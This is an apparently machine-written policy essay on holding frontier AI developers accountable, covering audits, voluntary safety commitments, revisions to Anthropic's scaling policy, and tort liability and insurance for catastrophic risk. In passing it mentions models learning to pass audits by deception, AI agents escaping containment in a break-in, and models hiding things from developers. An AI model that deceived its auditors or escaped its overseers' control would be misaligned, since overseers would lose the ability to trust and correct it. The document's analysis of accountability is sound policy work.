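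Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board because they think fixed standards go out of date too quickly. In their view, a standard written for ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been useless by the end of 2023, when ChatGPT could also handle images. The board would bring together developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed, and would keep consulting them as the technology changed.

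Under the proposal, auditors would also tell the public about dangerous faults, even those the developer fixed before release, because a company that relies on auditors to find its faults has already failed to build a safe system. Manheim and colleagues worry that developers who keep testing a model against the same simple audit may teach it to pass by deception. They want developers to publish their confidentiality agreements with auditors so that readers know what an auditor may not say. Apollo Research and Transluce have partly done this by describing their terms with OpenAI.

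Such a board would give outsiders a say in the standard and a place to challenge it, though developers could afford to send far more people to its meetings than translators could. The board would not decide what happens to a company that falls short. Manheim and colleagues leave that to regulators and legislators, since auditing is "not, in and of itself, a method to reduce risks".

### What audits and forums need from each other

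Supporters of audits can reply that they never meant audits to work alone. Liability, disclosure rules and whistleblower protection would make up for much of what an audit lacks. Brundage and colleagues already give regulators a role in their plan, and would protect good-faith researchers and auditors from legal action without creating "a liability gap". They also acknowledge that outsiders have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" what frontier AI does to them. Audits would help outsiders scrutinize it, but to contest it they would still need a court, a regulator or a panel.

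This reply is convincing where those other forums exist, but the translators have none. An audit can also weaken a forum that does exist. California's SB 813, for example, would have weakened the courts by giving certified developers a legal defence.

But forums also need audits, because without technical evidence they have to guess. A jury asked whether OpenAI should have spent more on containment would need to know roughly how likely its agents were to escape, and it could not learn this from the company's press releases. The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem. It could impose severe penalties but had little reliable information about who deserved them.

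### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were good on paper: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, heard that a factory could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements. The regulator was willing to punish factories, and had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before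 the study. But it distrusted the audits so much that it barely looked at them.

The regulator helped to design an experiment and, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, had members on the study team. The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
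- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges sent staff on unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors were apparently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

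Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with only 14% of repeat readings.

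The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in waste water and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

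Better audits reduced pollution where factories expected the regulator to act on the results. If the regulator had been unable to punish anyone, honest readings would probably have had much less effect.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one, though reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began. Some of the changes would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could repeat the measurement within a couple of weeks. Nobody has set such a limit for deception by an AI model, and there may be too few capable evaluators to assign them at random.

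A central fund would be easier to set up. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City required audits of AI without giving anybody much power to act on the results. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have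 been notified.

The audit consists mostly of dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem worth investigating. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it.

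In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues describe how 155 students looked for the audits of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two recruitment sites as a keen job applicant would. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. In total, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

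The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use the tool in any of these ways. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may think itself exempt or may be hiding a bad result, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

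The audits that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help someone suing them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 per violation per day.

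The study was done only a few months after the law took effect, and most of the employers it covered recruit Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Counting audits also misses one possible benefit of the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

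A rejected applicant could do little with an audit even if she found one. She can complain to the city, but the law gives her no right to sue and usually no right to have a person review her application. The duties also fall on employers rather than the software's developers, even though the developers usually hold the data that a thorough audit would need.

The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, as reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), adds that the department had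 particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints could hardly make up for this, because applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Inspectors would probably find more missing audits if they did not wait for complaints, but they would still be enforcing only a duty to publish numbers. An employer whose software selected women half as often as men would have to answer for that under older anti-discrimination laws, where the published audit could at least serve as evidence.

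## Whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce

Wright and colleagues found audits from only 18 of 391 New York employers, under a law that carried fines. AI developers usually face no penalty for breaking a safety pledge. If they keep their pledges anyway, a law requiring the same things would add little except cost. If they don't, self-government fails as a form of accountability, because the company decides both what it has to do and whether it has done it.

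### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

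The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. A zero, however, means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. Some zeros are therefore much more damning than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | What a zero probably means |
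|---|---|---|
| Report what the company's models can do | 16 | (No zeros) |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 | A broken promise, unless the company had no model powerful enough to count |
| Share non-public information about risks with governments | 2 | Not done, or done in private |
| Run a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model | 1, or 2 counting Palantir | Not done, or kept quiet for security |
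| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Little done, since a company would gain from publicising it |

The first two promises belong to the same commitment on public reporting. All sixteen companies kept the part that helps to sell models, but only five kept the other, which might put customers off.

Some of the averages are unreliable. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but this counts companies that made neither as passing automatically. The eight that made either averaged 84%. For protecting models from theft, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they scored Palantir inconsistently.

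The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments, in which case some companies mostly promised to keep doing what they already did.

### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

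When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other companies had joined by then. METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without one in late 2025, including four of the original sixteen. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

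In this case, failing to disclose is the same as failing to act, because the companies had promised to publish a document. The promise not to build or release a model with intolerable risks is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold for what is intolerable.

### What the two indexes measure

Two regular indexes cover more of what companies do, though neither strictly tests whether they keep their promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. For the 2024 edition, fourteen companies submitted standardised reports at the organisers' request, and some disclosed information they had never made public, though no law required it.

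The average then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, although it had published no framework for severe risks. A company can therefore be very open without having made the promise that matters most to safety researchers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Seven experts gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The experts judged the companies against the experts' own standards, not the companies' promises, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and also campaigns for stricter control of AI, so the results are best read as the opinion of well-informed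 critics.

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no published framework sixteen months after the Seoul deadline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable alternative.

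### Three changes to Anthropic's policy

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a history of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so its revisions are unusually easy to follow.

The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. A year later, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is plausible and the delay was trivial, but Anthropic doubled the time allowed after missing a deadline, and no outsider had a say in the change.

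The second change made it easier for Anthropic to meet its stricter security standard, which was meant to protect its more dangerous models from theft. The standard originally required protection against all thieves except highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised, calling this a minor revision. Later that month, it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

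The third change, in February 2026, was the most important. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0 removed that requirement and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now calls many of its own plans "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. In return, it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review it.

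Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 (2026) gives three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they could help anyone make a weapon.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, for instance, would probably take help from national security agencies.

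Anthropic adds that it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

One of the people who pushed for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The defender concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did, and called the change massive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many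 close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

The defender is probably right that Anthropic broke no rule of its own. But the promise to pause mattered most in a race with careless rivals, and Anthropic dropped it partly because such rivals existed. Anyone who had relied on the promise was relying on Anthropic to remain willing to keep it.

Some later revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. By July the company had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months. Outsiders who want to hold Anthropic to its policy first have to find out which version applied at the time.

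### Restraint without a legal duty

Anthropic's later conduct is the best evidence for the other side. On 30 November 2026, nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to protect them better against theft and make them follow human intentions more reliably. No incident had forced the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which held up some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

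A six-week delay is long when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic chose when it began and will decide when it ends. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public.

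Anthropic has also published unflattering information about itself. Its list of shortcomings from 2024 included tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company had changed its thresholds since the previous report. The company has also kept some smaller promises. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that found weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as hundreds of paid outside testers did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that it succeeded in October, though this is the company's own assessment.

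Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded assessors, and a government centre can now test early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In June President Trump asked developers more generally for early access. The final order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). In September the terms were still secret, and a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether companies are keeping to them.

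### How much the threat of law explains

Almost all of this happened under some prospect of legal force. Companies made the 2023 commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under export control rules. In the autumn, the White House was considering whether to make its accord with the companies binding (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). By the time of Anthropic's November delay, California had sued OpenAI and the Democrats were about to take control of Congress.

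Even some of the companies' candour has a legal explanation. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of such a filing.

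No company has been tested when it was sure that no law was coming. The closest case was in February 2026, when safety legislation had made little progress in Washington and Anthropic gave that climate as one of its reasons for dropping the pause.

Amodei argues that voluntary action can spread without law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But the four companies that had pledged to pause have since weakened those pledges, so bad examples may spread too.

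A company may do less voluntarily than it asks the law to require. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying a wait of 14 days.

### Which promises last

Companies tend to keep promises that are inexpensive, easy to observe and good for business. They are least reliable when keeping a promise would weaken their position against rivals. They don't always keep even inexpensive promises, since none of the sixteen companies had public evidence of helping citizens understand AI. Outsiders can't tell how often companies keep promises about security or private warnings to governments.

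The first deadlines under the White House accord are mostly for easy tasks, such as hiring an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, so that deadline is a better test of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

Success would be weak evidence even for those three. Suppose a company that takes the accord seriously has a 95% chance of hiring an auditor on time, and one that only wants the publicity has a 90% chance. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that the company is serious from 50% to only about 51% if it hires an auditor on time, and lower it to about 33% if it misses the deadline.

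The January deadline for minimum standards of control is a little more demanding. A much better test of whether companies keep their promises would come if an auditor found a serious fault just before a profitable launch. The accord does not require the company to delay the launch or tell the public what the auditor found.

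## Whether damages can deter harms that are diffuse or too large to pay for

A company might delay a profitable launch to avoid paying damages, even if it wouldn't delay the launch to keep a promise. But the threat of damages works only if the company expects someone to sue successfully and expects to pay for all the harm. Both are doubtful with frontier AI. The worst accidents could cost more than any developer owns, and some harms are spread across so many people, with each person harmed so little, that nobody can win a lawsuit over them.

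### When lawsuits work better than rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two main ways of controlling dangerous activities in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes people pay after an accident, while regulation tells them beforehand what to do. Shavell identified four conditions that decide which works better:

| Condition | Favours liability if | Favours regulation if | Frontier AI |
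|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risks better than officials do | Officials understand them at least as well | Favours liability, since developers know most about their own models |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for the worst harm it might cause | The harm could exceed its assets | Favours regulation for catastrophes and liability for most smaller accidents |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them and prove it | Victims are scattered, or the harm appears slowly | Mixed: Hugging Face could sue over a break-in, but a voter who no longer trusts the news could not |
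| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have little to do | Lawsuits are frequent and expensive | Slightly favours liability, though supervising a handful of developers is fairly cheap |

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, responds to three scholars who think injury law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. His main argument, which he explained on the podcast AXRP in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is that even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems, so no official can specify the steps for doing so. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for those steps itself, or to wait six months for better tools.

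That is a good argument for keeping liability, but not for relying on it alone. Shavell concluded in a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that combining liability with regulation is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and companies take too little care under liability alone because they may never be sued or may be unable to pay.

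### When the bill is larger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the threat of a $100,000 award deters them no more than the threat of a $30,000 award.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. But the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is at most 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. The threat of damages therefore gives it only 0.5% of the incentive society would want it to have.

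Now suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $1 billion a year. This would reduce the expected harm to the public by $5 billion a year but save the developer only $25 million in expected damages. A manager who considered only damages would not spend the money.

In Shavell's model, the socially optimal spending on care, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care and *L* is the loss. A risk-neutral company with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, and it may enter a business it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

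The example leaves out some reasons for developers to be careful. Executives could themselves suffer from the harm their company causes, and owners can lose the company's whole market value, which may be far more than its assets. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, the same calculation gives $1.4 billion a year, or 14% of the expected harm. That would still leave most of the risk with other people.

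Shavell found that negligence, under which a careful company owes nothing, deters harm better than strict liability when the defendant can't pay for all the harm. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and halving the risk would cost $40 million a year. Under strict liability, the precaution would save it only $25 million, so it would not take it. Under negligence, the precaution would save it the full $50 million, so it would. This counts against Weil, who argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, with strict liability for the harm. But negligence has this advantage only when precautions are cheap and courts know which ones to demand. If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, the developer would save money by skipping it under either rule.

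Most of the remedies Shavell considered have problems when applied to AI. The state could require a minimum level of assets, but no company has $10 trillion. Courts could extend liability to a developer's investors, but this would work best if the investors could control the developer, and Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock with no general vote. Criminal penalties can deter people whom damages don't, but trials and prisons are expensive. Safety regulation can require care regardless of a company's assets, though it doesn't make the company pay for the risk that remains after it has followed the rules.

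### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. A company that survives such an accident can still pay. The damages would cover the risk it imposed on everyone else, including the risk of disasters that would leave no court to hear a claim.

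In the example, the developer would have to pay an average of $10 billion a year to face the full expected harm. If near misses came once every two years, it would have to pay $20 billion for each. If they came once every ten years, it would have to pay $100 billion for each, twice its $50 billion in assets. The remedy therefore works only if near misses are fairly common, which in this case means at least once every five years.

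Weil gave AXRP an example of how large the sums could become. He imagined a system with a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. With a world population of eight billion, the expected deaths are 100 + 8,000 = 8,100. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American agencies use, this comes to $81 billion. Weil would divide this amount among the smaller accidents the system was likely to cause, but a jury would first have to believe the estimate.

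The hardest part is deciding which probabilities to believe, because experts disagree about them by many orders of magnitude. Weil replies that a jury would judge what the developer should have thought about this system when it decided to use it, rather than estimate the overall danger of AI. The way the system failed would be evidence. In a case about the July break-in, for instance, a jury could consider how far the agents got and what stopped them from going further. Juries already set damages for pain and suffering after hearing experts who disagree. Weil thinks random mistakes matter little as long as juries don't lean consistently one way, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

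That reply works for car accidents, where insurers can average over thousands of verdicts, but a frontier developer might face only a few. If the correct award were $20 billion, a jury that overestimated the risk tenfold would award $200 billion and destroy the company, while a jury that underestimated it tenfold would award $2 billion, which the company might pay and then carry on as before.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that would raise damages according to how many items on a checklist of dangerous features applied to the accident. Weil finds the formula arbitrary, partly because many of the features come in degrees, but he accepts that legislators could write a better one into law. His own formula depends on how much catastrophic risk the developer created and how much that risk would fall if developers worked harder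 to prevent accidents like the one in court.

Weil includes the second of these quantities because a developer might otherwise train its agents to avoid the small, visible accidents that serve as warnings, without making a large disaster any less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would put the heaviest damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another number that nobody can measure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that a developer would get only a noisy signal from such awards and might not know what to do differently.

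Weil answers doubts about whether juries can know enough by arguing that regulators must know even more. A jury needs to know only how large the risk is, while a regulator must also know which precautions would reduce it. This argument holds for detailed rules about how to build a model, but less well for simple ones, such as a rule that developers keep their monitors running during dangerous tests.

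Constitutional limits on punitive damages are a more immediate obstacle. American courts generally award them only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the victim's loss would satisfy due process. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, nine times that would be $450 million, about 2% of the $20 billion in the example. The court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case.

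Weil has one helpful precedent, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that upheld a $10 million punitive award on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. But that scheme threatened one business with a loss of millions, which is far smaller than a loss of trillions to the whole world. Weil told AXRP that juries would have to work within the constitutional limits. Legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't overrule the Supreme Court on due process. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls his proposals "much more controversial" than his account of existing law.

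### What insurance can and cannot do

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for the risk every year, rather than only after an accident. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. No company would buy that much voluntarily, because only $50 million of the premium, or 0.5%, would protect its own assets, and the rest would protect other people.

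Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that customers have less reason to be careful because somebody else will pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to reduce it if they can't. An insurer could probably check whether OpenAI's monitors were running, and charge more if they weren't, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a model was hiding something from its developer.

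Insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which insurers enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. In other cases they underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for the AI Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the subject, thinks a broad insurance requirement for AI would do little good. He prefers one limited to catastrophes, with a specialised insurer covering the few major developers. Ideally the developers would jointly own this insurer, and none could meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

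The cover available today is far too small. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, insurance policies topped out at around $10 billion, which is 0.1% of the loss in the example. Some insurers exclude AI risks altogether, and Trout lists several start-ups trying to fill the gap. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for the lawsuits it could face. Insurers lack reliable data on past losses to price the risk. Semafor points out that they had the same problem with hacking in the 2010s and largely adapted after heavy losses by raising premiums and narrowing their cover, but they may not get the chance to learn from an AI catastrophe.

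As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). It also said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies list a wide range of dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of the risk. But Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

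Anthropic repeated the warning in an amended filing on 10 November, and four campaign groups soon quoted it in court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups want an injunction, not damages. An injunction avoids the judgment-proof problem because a company doesn't need $10 trillion to obey it, but the groups must persuade a judge to act before the catastrophe they fear happens.

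### The nuclear model

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large American reactor must now buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

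The arrangement gives every operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. It has never faced a severe test. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $71 million. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen (then nearly $190 billion), about twelve times the American pool.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable to the victims. This would reduce litigation and let insurers know the most they could lose. According to the paper, a cap would not encourage carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. That is right if the cap is at least as high as the developer's assets. But if Congress capped liability at $20 billion,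 the developer in the example would expect to pay only $20 million a year, less than half of what it expects to pay now.

A shared pool for AI would also be far too small to compensate the victims of a $10 trillion loss. If six developers each promised to pay $20 billion after any member's accident, the pool would cover $120 billion, or 1.2% of the loss. It might still improve safety, since none of the six would want to pay for a rival's recklessness.

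*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers according to their risk. In the example, the developer would pay $10 billion a year whether or not there were any near misses. Officials would have to estimate the same probabilities that Weil's juries would struggle to estimate, though they could revise their estimates every year and apply them to all developers alike. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests starting with an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers what imagined attacks would cost them, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. The exercise would help officials estimate the size of the losses but not their likelihood. No government could pay out after human extinction, so the premium for that risk could only deter.

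### Lost jobs and lost trust

When harms are diffuse, a developer that could easily pay damages may still owe nothing. A translator who has lost her income to AI would first have to prove that a developer caused her loss. Her clients may have used models from several developers, and each client made its own decision to stop hiring her. If one developer had never released its model, the clients would probably have used another developer's.

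Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In 1980 California's supreme court ruled on a case brought by women with cancer whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy. The women couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those companies had sold the same harmful drug, whereas the translator is complaining about different products that work well, and ordinary competition is not a legal wrong even when it ruins somebody.

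The translator would also face the rule against recovering pure economic loss, which defeated the claims of businesses that lost customers after the California gas leak. Judges fear that without this rule, a single mistake could lead to endless claims, first from the translator, then from her landlord, then from the café where she used to have lunch.

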